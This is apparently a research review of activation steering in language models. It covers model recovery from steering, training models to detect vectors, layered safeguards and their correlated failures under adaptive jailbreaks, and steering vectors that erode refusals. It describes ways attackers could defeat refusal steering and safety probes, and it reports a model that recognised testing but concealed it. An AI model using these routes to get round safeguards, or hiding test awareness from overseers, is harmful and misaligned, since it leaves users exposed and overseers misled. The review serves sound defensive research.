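Here c is a constant, and each dictionary entry, called a latent, has a direction d and a value f that is usually zero. A latent often corresponds to a recognisable topic, such as cooking terms, and its direction d can then serve as the steering vector.

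The models answered 38 practical questions, such as how to organise a closet. For each question, McKenzie and colleagues excluded latents that were already active in ordinary answers. They also excluded latents with abstract labels, because models have trouble recognising abstract steering as abnormal.

The required steering strength varied by latent, so the experimenters calibrated it for each one. They aimed for an average first-attempt score of 30 out of 100, compared with about 90 without steering. Most first attempts were either largely on topic or completely derailed, so few scored near the average.

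To score recovery, a second model split each reply wherever the steered model explicitly started again, for instance with "wait, that's not right". It then rated each attempt on how well it answered the question and avoided the steered topic. A reply counted as a recovery if its last attempt scored at all higher than its first. In one example, a vector for body positions turned an explanation of probability into a discussion of standing and sitting, which scored 0. The model then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave an explanation that scored 75, though it still included a reference to optics.

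The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Condition | Replies with a restart | Replies that recover |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 0% |
| Steering | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Steering with vectors from Wikipedia articles | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Steering, with a sentence about staying on topic | 31.7% | 14.8% |
| Steering, with 26 selected latents switched off | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Steering, with 26 random latents switched off | 7.9% | 4.2% |

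The four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, recovered in less than 1% of replies. Size may not be the reason, since the models also differ in architecture and training. The 70B model's autoencoder came from layer 50, but McKenzie and colleagues steered the model at layer 33, partly because recovery was easier to interpret there. This may have raised its recovery rate. That rate, 3.8%, is a share of all replies, including those that never left the topic, so the rate among derailed replies must be somewhat higher.

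### One sentence against the vector

The added sentence told the model to "stop and force yourself to get back on track" if it noticed itself going off-topic. This raised the recovery rate from 3.8% to 14.8%, or by about 1.5 in log-odds. It is the most direct evidence that a prompt can work against a steering vector that is still active.

The sentence mainly made restarts more common. First attempts scored about the same with or without it, so it did not prevent the derailment. About half of restarts improved the answer in both conditions. The log-odds formula doesn't describe this kind of opposition, because it treats an opposing prompt as a constant shift that would already affect the first attempt.

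McKenzie and colleagues tried six sentences and reported the one with the largest average improvement across models, so 14.8% may slightly overstate the effect. They also don't report how often the sentence causes restarts without steering. They suggest that the sentence might activate some existing form of self-monitoring, or might simply make phrases such as "wait" more likely.

Training had a similar effect. After fine-tuning on synthetic examples of self-correction, Llama-3.1-8B restarted more often under steering, but the share of restarts that improved the answer didn't rise. The examples involved no steering, so the model got no practice at staying on topic while a vector pushed it away.

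### What triggers the restart

A steered model could restart its reply because it detects the altered activations or because the text it has already written is off-topic. To separate these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues had an unsteered copy of Llama-3.3-70B continue the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered replies as if it had written them.

The unsteered copy restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of its restarts improved the answer. On the same questions, the steered model restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of its restarts improved the answer. The steered model's rate is below 7.4% here because the test needed long off-topic passages, which excluded replies that recovered early. Off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart, but continued steering seems to make restarts rarer and less successful.

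This leaves the question of how the model stays on topic after restarting. The corrected text itself might help, since a model tends to continue whatever it has just written. McKenzie and colleagues compared three kinds of steered text across 447 successful recoveries, using a simpler relevance score:

- Steered text with nothing before it scored 8.7.
- Steered text that followed an on-topic passage, written without steering and as long as the model's own correction, scored 30.4.
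- The text the model actually wrote after restarting scored 54.5.

The score rose by 21.8 points with the on-topic passage and by 45.8 with the natural recovery, so ordinary continuation explains about half of the improvement. The other half might come from the particular words of the correction or from some internal process that counteracts the vector. Selection could also contribute, because the 447 episodes include only cases where the model's last attempt had already scored higher than its first, while the comparison texts were not selected by score.

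### Switching off the associated latents

McKenzie and colleagues then looked for latents that contribute to self-correction. They paired questions with the right answers and with answers to other questions, and found 26 latents whose activity differed between the two sets. Setting all 26 to zero during steering cut the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. Doing the same to random latents with similar activity did not reduce the rate.

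The effect is probably real, since each of the two main conditions had nearly 5,000 replies, but most recoveries still occurred without these latents. A check on 20 new questions adds little evidence, because the rate fell from 5.0% to 3.8%, a difference of about three replies out of 240.

The latents' function is also unclear. About half were more active on off-topic text, as expected of a detector, while the rest showed no difference or the opposite pattern. Switching off either group reduced recovery on the new questions. McKenzie and colleagues conclude only that the set contributes to explicit self-correction, not that they have found a monitoring circuit. *Introducing the AE Alignment Podcast*, a post from the lead researchers' organisation, AE Studio, describes the result as evidence for dedicated consistency-checking circuits, but the published data don't establish that such circuits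 exist.

### Resistance without a restart

Counting explicit restarts misses any recovery that happens without one. McKenzie and colleagues tried to score gradual returns to the topic, but their judge model rated them far higher than a human did. Other experiments look for resistance inside the network. Heyman and Vandeputte had already observed later layers partly correcting for a constant steering vector.

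Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activations at an early layer and measured the change near the end of the network. Rotations had little effect until they passed a threshold. In six models, directions built from contrasting prompts crossed this threshold more easily than mixtures of two such directions. Their fitted curve implies that an even mixture of two equally effective directions has to be only about 5% larger than either one alone to cross it. Random directions showed no such difference. A vector that mixes several concepts may therefore need slightly more strength than a vector for a single concept.

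Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of seven model families, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer added. The reversal grows with the size of the previous layer's contribution. They suggest this helps explain why steering often needs large strengths. The reversal also happens on ordinary text, so it isn't specific to steering.

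*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) describes basins, which are regions of activation space that later layers pull nearby activations towards. In their account, steering works when it moves an activation from one basin to another. Llama 3 8B Instruct has neighbouring basins for complying and refusing. Moving only the activation of a reply's first token into the refusal basin made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue, and the activations of later tokens tended to stay there without further steering.

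They also used basins to set the steering strength separately for each token when steering from English to Chinese. On web text, the model's most likely next token was Chinese 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed strength. The gain is modest, but it supports the idea that some vectors fail because they move activations too little to reach a basin or so far that they overshoot it. An opposing prompt might keep activations further from the boundary, which could explain how a prompt that had little effect on its own blocked most of the corrigibility vector's effect on Llama 2. This is a guess, because these experiments didn't combine vectors with opposing instructions.

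### Training models to detect steering

A model that could detect a vector directly might be able to resist it before writing any off-topic text. Some models can detect vectors to a limited extent without special training. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named an added concept about 20% of the time at suitable layers and strengths. Prompts can also improve detection. In *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters was given a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. Its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

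Tests of whether a model can detect an injected thought need careful controls. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) found that adding a vector to Llama-3.1-8B made "Yes" more likely in reply to any question. The increase was the same for a question about an injected thought as for one about whether humans can breathe underwater.

*Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) fine-tuned seven models to report whether a steering vector was present and which concept it represented. The training examples included prompts with no vector, with random noise and with a misleading suggestion about the concept. On 121 new concepts, detection rates ranged from 43.3% for Llama 3 8B to 95.5% for Qwen 2.5 32B, with no false alarms on unsteered prompts. The best model also named the right concept in 71.2% of trials, which a bias towards answering "Yes" could not produce.

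The detectors mostly recognised vectors similar to those used in training. For Gemma 2 9B, the detection rate was at least 64% for construction methods that produced similar directions, but below 10% for methods such as principal component analysis, which produced quite different directions. The share of correct answers also fell, to 70%, when the system prompt discussed another concept.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa then tested whether detection made the models harder to steer. They asked the models factual questions from the PopQA benchmark while steering them towards a particular wrong answer. The table shows how often each model gave that answer, averaged over six steering strengths.

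| Model | Before detection training | After detection training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.2% | 28.6% |

All five models gave the targeted wrong answer more often after training, partly because some of the untrained models' replies were too incoherent to contain it. At the highest steering strength, 55% of the untrained Qwen 32B model's replies were incoherent, while the trained version stayed fluent and often gave the targeted answer.

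Training also damaged the models more generally. Gemma's score on school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, and its susceptibility rose more than any other model's. Comparing the trained models with models given the same amount of unrelated training would show how much of the change comes from learning to detect steering.

A test on harmful requests has a similar problem. Detection training raised Qwen 32B's compliance without steering from 1% to 23%. Steering with a compliance vector at the highest strength raised it to 19% in the original model and 55% in the trained one. The increase is larger after training in percentage points (32 against 18) but smaller in log-odds (1.4 against 3.1). The log-odds comparison is rough because the original model's 1% is a single request out of 100. Still, the trained model's higher compliance may come more from weakened safety training than from greater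 sensitivity to the vector.

None of these results suggests that detecting steering helps a model resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa propose that later layers turn the vector's effect into a signal for the verbal report, but that nothing uses this signal to cancel the vector's influence on other answers. They suggest training models to answer correctly despite steering. An easier experiment would be to instruct a detection-trained model to correct itself, since the models in the factual and safety tests weren't instructed to act on what they detected.

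### Protection from tampering or interference with safety

McKenzie and colleagues point out that resistance could protect a model from someone who tampers with its activations, but could also undo steering that a company adds for safety. They argue that the model can't distinguish tampering from safety steering.

The prefilling test suggests that restarts depend on how the vector changes the text, whatever the vector's purpose. A vector for body positions puts obviously off-topic text into an answer about probability. A vector for honesty or refusal usually keeps the reply on the user's topic, so it should trigger fewer such restarts. An attacker's vector for compliance with harmful requests should also trigger fewer, because the resulting answer would be relevant and fluent. Natural resistance may therefore do little to hinder steering toward honesty or refusal, or to stop an attacker,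 especially at a rate of 3.8%.

Prompting could change that, and seems likely to help attackers more than defenders. Anyone who can add vectors to a running model can probably also delete a protective sentence from its prompt. An ordinary user can't remove a company's steering vector but can write a prompt that encourages restarts, for example by telling the model to stop and begin again whenever it starts to refuse. McKenzie and colleagues didn't test such a prompt, and they list steering towards honesty and harmful content among the cases still to be studied.

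## Prompts and steering as layers of a deployed safety system

A company that runs its own model controls both the system prompt and the activations, while most attackers can only send text. They can tell the model to ignore its instructions but can't delete a steering vector. When Wu and colleagues tested such messages, the written instructions accordingly lost more of their effect than the vectors did.

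A prompt can give the assistant specific facts and rules that a vector can't, such as that it works for a bank, that it may explain fees but not recommend shares, and that the refund limit changed last week. A vector can make refusal more likely, but it can't specify which refunds to refuse. Staff can also read a prompt and correct it in minutes, whereas a new vector needs tests of its layer, strength and side effects.

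Using prompts and steering together makes a system safer only to the extent that they fail on different attacks. The steering vector also has to leave the model's other protections intact, and vectors built for harmless purposes often weaken them.

### What a second layer adds

Suppose a safety prompt fails on 20% of attacks and a vector fails on 10%. If the failures are independent, both fail on 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of attacks. If every attack that beats the vector also beats the prompt, both fail on 10%, and the prompt adds nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for the cases in between:

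P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1−p₁) × p₂(1−p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the separate failure rates, and ρ is the correlation between the failures. With failure rates of 20% and 10%, the formula becomes 2% + 12% × ρ. The correlation can't exceed 0.67 in this case, because the two failure rates differ.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, converts a joint failure rate P into the number of independent layers that would produce it:

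n = ln P / ln g

Here g is the geometric mean of the separate failure rates, about 14% in the example. The table applies both formulas.

| Correlation between failures | Both fail | Equivalent independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 4.4% | 1.6 |
| 0.43 | 7.2% | 1.3 |
| 0.67 | 10.0% | 1.2 |

A correlation of 0.43 is realistic for some safeguards. Yang found this median correlation between pairs of language models judging whether an AI agent's proposed action, such as deleting a database, should go ahead. Of the 560 actions that should have been blocked, two of the judges each missed 10.5%, and both missed the same 5.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have missed 1.1%.

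Pairing a judge with a different kind of safeguard, a set of 174 text patterns, worked much better. The patterns alone missed 13.4% of the actions, while the pair missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent. Yang's estimates were too imprecise to establish that independence. The tests also included no attacker who adapted to the safeguards, and someone who knew the patterns could write an action that matches none of them.

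A safeguard's accuracy on its own poorly predicted how much it added to the other safeguards. New patterns for cloud services cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a human as misses, but they caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed.

Like the two judges, a prompt and a steering vector work through the same model, so a disguised request that the model doesn't represent as harmful may defeat both. But a message that cancels the system prompt attacks only the prompt. How much their failures overlap should therefore depend on the attack, and no published study seems to have measured this overlap for a prompt and a vector.

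### Several safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed made the closest measurements. They placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, none of which used steering. One was a system prompt that encourages refusal, and two were probes, which are simple classifiers that read the model's activations. The others included text filters and a guard model, a separate language model that classifies requests and replies. The researchers used an automated search to look for prompts that would get past each safeguard on 100 harmful requests, and ran every search three times.

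The system prompt gave no measurable protection against this search, which succeeded on 75% of attempts with the prompt and 74% with no safeguard. Against a fixed attack, the same prompt cut the success rate from 32% to 13%. The guard model cut the adaptive attack's success rate to 3%, but a second kind of search raised it to 19%. A developer therefore can't assume that a failure rate measured against one attack, such as 20% or 10%, holds for another.

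Correlations between the failures of the six safeguards other than the guard model ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Choosing more varied mechanisms might not lower them much, because two runs of the search against the undefended model already had a correlation of 0.62. Harmful responses are easier to elicit from this model for some requests than for others. After Alotaibi and Ahmed accounted for that difference, the average correlation fell from 0.59 to 0.17.

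They also attacked combinations of safeguards directly. The pair closest to combining a prompt with an intervention on activations was the system prompt and a probe at a middle layer. From separate tests, one would expect 67% of attacks to beat both, but 76% did, slightly more than the 73% that beat the probe alone. The six weaker safeguards together let through 57%, compared with a prediction of 47%. An attacker who faces a combination can search for prompts that defeat all of it, so separate tests may make the combination look safer than it is.

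The discrepancy was larger for harmless requests. The model refused 8% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones when it had no safeguard, and 39% with the system prompt. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60% of the requests were refused by at least one of them, but the full system refused 83%. For 23 out of 100 requests, every safeguard accepted the request alone but the full system refused it. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to safeguards that change how the model generates its reply, since each one changes what the others act on.

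### A prompt and a vector shape the same reply

Filters act separately, so a request gets through only if every filter accepts it, whereas a prompt and a steering vector both act on the same reply. Their combined push towards refusal may stop an attack that beats each of them alone, but if they interfere with each other, an attack that each would stop alone may succeed. The overlap formula describes two separate tests, so it can't predict the result of using both.

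If the effects add in log-odds, the prediction uses the odds of attack success, p/(1−p), in three arms:

odds with both = (odds with prompt × odds with vector) / odds with neither

The result depends on how often the attack succeeds with no safeguard. The table uses the earlier failure rates of 20% for the prompt and 10% for the vector.

| Attack success with neither | Attack success with both, if additive |
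|---|---|
| 30% | 6.1% |
| 50% | 2.7% |
| 80% | 0.7% |

A prompt that lowers an attack's success rate from 30% without safeguards to 20% adds little to the vector, while one that lowers it from 80% to 20% has a large effect. These figures assume that all attacks are equally strong. If a few attacks defeat every safeguard, the combined failure rate can't fall below the share of attempts that use them, as is also true of filters.

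### When a vector for helpfulness weakens refusals

A company may add a steering vector for reasons unrelated to safety, such as reducing needless refusals or producing valid JSON. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of vector on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it.

They built the compliance vector from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with the start of a refusal and the start of a helpful answer. They built the JSON vector using the method of Stolfo and colleagues. The compliance vector reduced Gemma's refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised its share of valid JSON from 69% to 81%.

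Both vectors also made the models less safe. The tests used 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, first as written and then through an automated jailbreak that adapts its prompts to the target model. On Llama 2, the jailbreak succeeded 77% of the time alone, 95% with the compliance vector and 89% with the JSON vector, so most of the success came from the jailbreak. On Gemma, the jailbreak succeeded 93.5% of the time with the compliance vector and 90.3% with the JSON vector.

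For Llama 3, the results cover all four combinations of attack and compliance vector. The last row gives results for a modified vector meant to be safer.

| Vector | Harmful requests as written | With jailbreak | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 73% | 2% |
| Compliance | 36% | 93% | 0% |
| Compliance, with refusals of harmful requests | 5% | 76% | 1% |

Xiong and colleagues describe steering as a "force multiplier" for jailbreaks. On Llama 3, however, the compliance vector raised the success rate of plain requests by 32 percentage points and that of jailbreaks by 20 (2.6 and 1.6 in log-odds). If the effects of the vector and the jailbreak had added fully in log-odds, the success rate with both would have been 97% instead of 93%. The vector is dangerous here because it weakens refusal even without a jailbreak.

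On GPT-OSS-20B, a newer model, the compliance vector looked more like a multiplier. It raised attack success from 0% to 6% on plain requests and from 62% to 84% with the jailbreak. But these figures come from only 50 requests. If the true rate on plain requests without steering was 2% instead of 0%, the same shift in log-odds would explain both increases.

The modified vector, which Xiong and colleagues call STEER-BIND, came from 50 harmless requests paired with the beginnings of helpful replies and 50 harmful requests paired with refusals. It removed nearly all the damage on Llama 3. But it may also have been less effective at the compliance vector's purpose of reducing refusals of harmless requests, which fell only from 2% to 1%. That difference of one reply in 100 is too small to show whether the modified vector is still useful.

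### Why the damage might occur

Xiong and colleagues propose that steering mainly changes the first few words of a reply. Safety training makes a model likely to open with a refusal when a request is harmful, and the rest of the reply usually matches its opening. If a vector makes the model begin with "Sure" or an opening bracket, the rest is more likely to comply. In line with this, both vectors changed the next-token probabilities most over the first few tokens, particularly on harmful requests.

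They also suggest that steering makes harmful requests look harmless inside the model. If a later layer tests for harm by taking a weighted sum w·h of the activations, adding αv changes that sum by

α × (w·v)

Any steering vector that is not perpendicular to w can therefore affect refusal, whatever its purpose. Xiong and colleagues illustrated this with a two-dimensional map of activations at layer 30, on which they marked a boundary between harmful and harmless requests. The compliance vector moved 61% of the harmful requests across the boundary, and the JSON vector moved 58%.

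The map is weak evidence because reducing thousands of dimensions to two distorts distances. It also gives almost the same result for two vectors with very different effects. On another set of harmful requests, the compliance vector cut Llama 3's refusals from 86% to 30%, while the JSON vector cut them only to 83%.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested the geometric explanation more directly. They steered six models (3 to 32 billion parameters) with contrastive activation addition vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. None of the vectors targeted refusal. For each model, they also built a refusal direction from the difference between activations on harmful and harmless instructions.

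On 100 plain harmful requests from JailbreakBench, steering usually changed attack success by less than 15 percentage points. With two simple jailbreak templates, the change often exceeded 30 points. The largest increase was 57 points and the largest decrease was 50. Some effects on plain requests were also large. On Qwen2.5-14B, steering towards self-awareness raised attack success from 4% to 42% without a jailbreak, and to 80% with one.

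The larger changes under attack could occur even if steering and jailbreaks don't reinforce each other, because the same shift in log-odds that raises a success rate from 4% to 15% would raise one from 40% to 74%. A vector can therefore look nearly harmless if it is tested only on plain requests.

Attacks mostly became more successful when the vector pointed against r and less successful when it pointed along r. Under one of the templates, the correlation between a vector's similarity to r and its effect on attack success was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, showed no such relationship. A vector's meaning predicted its effect less reliably than its direction did, since a vector for coordinating with other AIs lowered attack success.

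If this overlap were the whole cause, removing it should remove the effect. Li and colleagues subtracted the part of each vector that lies along r, a unit vector in this formula:

v′ = v − (v·r) × r

In the five larger models, the average change in attack success shrank by only 15% to 25%. On Qwen2.5-14B under the same template, for example, it fell from 20.6 points to 17.4. The overlap therefore causes part of the effect, but much less than one would expect from the correlations. To explain this, Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may depend on several directions, or that later layers may recreate what the subtraction removed.

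The same overlap affected harmless requests. In the Qwen models, the self-awareness vector reduced false refusals, while a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights, which pointed along the refusal direction, increased them sharply. A developer can check a new vector's similarity to the refusal direction with little compute before running any attack tests, but a similarity near zero doesn't show that the vector is safe.

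Neither study included a system prompt with safety rules. Going by the log-odds formula, such a prompt would have to lower the log-odds of complying with a plain harmful request by 2.6 to offset the compliance vector on Llama 3, without bringing back the refusals that the vector was meant to remove.

### Steering only when a condition is met

A company can avoid some of these side effects by adding the vector only to certain requests. Conditional steering uses a rule such as

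h′ = h + α × v if c·h > t, and h′ = h otherwise

Here c is a direction that separates one kind of request from another, and t is a threshold. The condition would detect harmful requests for a refusal vector and harmless ones for a compliance vector. Xiong and colleagues took their procedure for building the compliance vector from Conditional Activation Steering but applied the vector to every request, so their results don't show how much damage a condition would have prevented.

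The benefit is easy to calculate if the condition is accurate. Suppose a refusal vector cuts attack success from 30% to 10% and raises false refusals from 2% to 12%. If the condition detects 95% of harmful requests and wrongly fires on 1% of harmless ones, the averages become:

- **Attack success:** 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 30% = 11%
- **False refusals:** 0.01 × 12% + 0.99 × 2% = 2.1%

The company keeps almost all the protection and avoids almost all the side effects on harmless requests. Those side effects, including less fluent text, would occur only on the 1% of harmless requests that trigger the condition.

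However, attackers can target the condition. Alotaibi and Ahmed's middle-layer probe does what such a condition would need to do. With its threshold set to fire on 1% of ordinary instructions, it caught 89% of plain harmful requests on Vicuna-7B but none of the prompts from the adaptive search. On Llama-2-7b-chat, it caught 94% of the plain requests and 49% of the adaptive prompts. If the condition in the example never fired during an attack, attack success would return to 30%, the rate without the vector.

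False alarms were also more common than the 1% setting suggests. On harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones, adding the probe raised the refusal rate from 8% to 26%. A refusal vector triggered by a probe like this would switch on for many of the borderline requests that the company most wants the model to handle well.

An error in the condition does more damage with a compliance vector. A harmful request disguised as harmless would switch the vector on, and the vector would then weaken the model's own refusal of that request. A company could reduce this risk by leaving the vector off unless the request is clearly harmless, but a larger number of harmless requests would then miss its benefit.

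A condition can also apply to each token instead of each request. The threshold methods of Herbster and colleagues work this way, and mirror steering reduced general knowledge much less than fixed steering did. The choice matters when steering against a malicious system prompt, because a condition that checks only the user's message would miss instructions in the system prompt.

### Testing the combination

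A company that plans to use a prompt and a vector together needs to test the exact configuration it will release. The following procedure brings together the checks from these experiments:

1. **Fix the setup.** Use the same model version, sampling settings and judge throughout, and log the version with every reply. For one of Yang's judges, the provider used a different model version from the one requested in 50 of 112 batches.
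2. **Run all four arms.** Test neither control, the prompt, the vector and both. Use at least three steering strengths, with and without the prompt, because the best strength may be lower when the prompt is present.
3. **Use three sets of requests.** Include plain harmful requests, the same requests under attack, and harmless requests. Some of the harmless ones should resemble harmful ones.
4. **Attack in two ways.** Send the same attack prompts to every arm to measure how failures overlap. Then let an automated attack adapt to each arm separately, and repeat the search at least three times. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests on Llama 2, the third run overturned a conclusion that the first two had supported.
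5. **Continue the conversation.** Compare early and late replies, since a prompt may fade and a vector's damage may build up.
6. **Score every arm for harm, refusal and quality.** Count incoherent replies separately, because a garbled reply to a harmful request isn't evidence of good judgment. Quality should include correct answers as well as fluency.
7. **Compare the arms on each request.** Report which attacks beat the prompt, the vector and both together, and calculate the interaction in log-odds.

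Testing three steering strengths plus zero, each with and without the prompt, gives eight configurations. Running these on three sets of requests takes 24 tests, or 48 if each runs in both short and long conversations. Each test also has to be fairly large, because even if no attack succeeds in 100 attempts, the true success rate could still be about 3%, above the 2% predicted in the example with independent failures.

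The choice of judge and the way unclear results are counted can both change the conclusion. Xiong and colleagues used two automated judges to measure how often unsteered Llama 3 refused harmful requests, and got 25% with one and 86% with the other. Alotaibi and Ahmed's main judge sometimes declined to rate a reply, mostly when the attack had succeeded. Counting those cases as safe would have lowered the measured attack success by 7 to 9 points for most safeguards. In Yang's study, one judge missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if a referral to a human counted as a catch and 9.8% if it didn't. A company should therefore decide in advance how to count unclear results and have people check a sample of replies.

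No published study seems to carry out the whole procedure. Heyman and Vandeputte ran all four arms and measured coherence, but did not include attacks. Wu and colleagues compared how well a written rule and a vector held up under attack. Herbster and colleagues tested vectors against malicious system prompts over several turns. They checked quality but included no defensive instruction. Xiong and colleagues crossed steering with jailbreaks and measured quality and false refusals. Li and colleagues did the same at several strengths, but checked quality less thoroughly. Neither of these last two teams added a safety prompt. The central question for a hybrid defence is whether both controls together withstand an adaptive attack better than the stronger one alone, and this remains untested.

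### What companies are known to use

No company seems to have publicly described protecting a released product with both a safety prompt and a steering vector. Companies have said more about reading activations than about changing them. A monitor reads activations without changing them, so it can't make a reply less fluent or weaken a refusal. It also can't improve a reply unless its output triggers something else, such as a block or a human review.

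Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic is working on such monitors because, as models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, people who read only the text may miss more misbehaviour. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into words, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

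*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. One model turns an activation into a written description, and another reconstructs the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where Claude recognised that it was being tested but didn't say so.

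A company could apply a steering vector only when a monitor detects signs of a problem in the model's activations. The vector would then be off during any attack the monitor missed, so the company would need to test the monitor and the vector together as well as separately.
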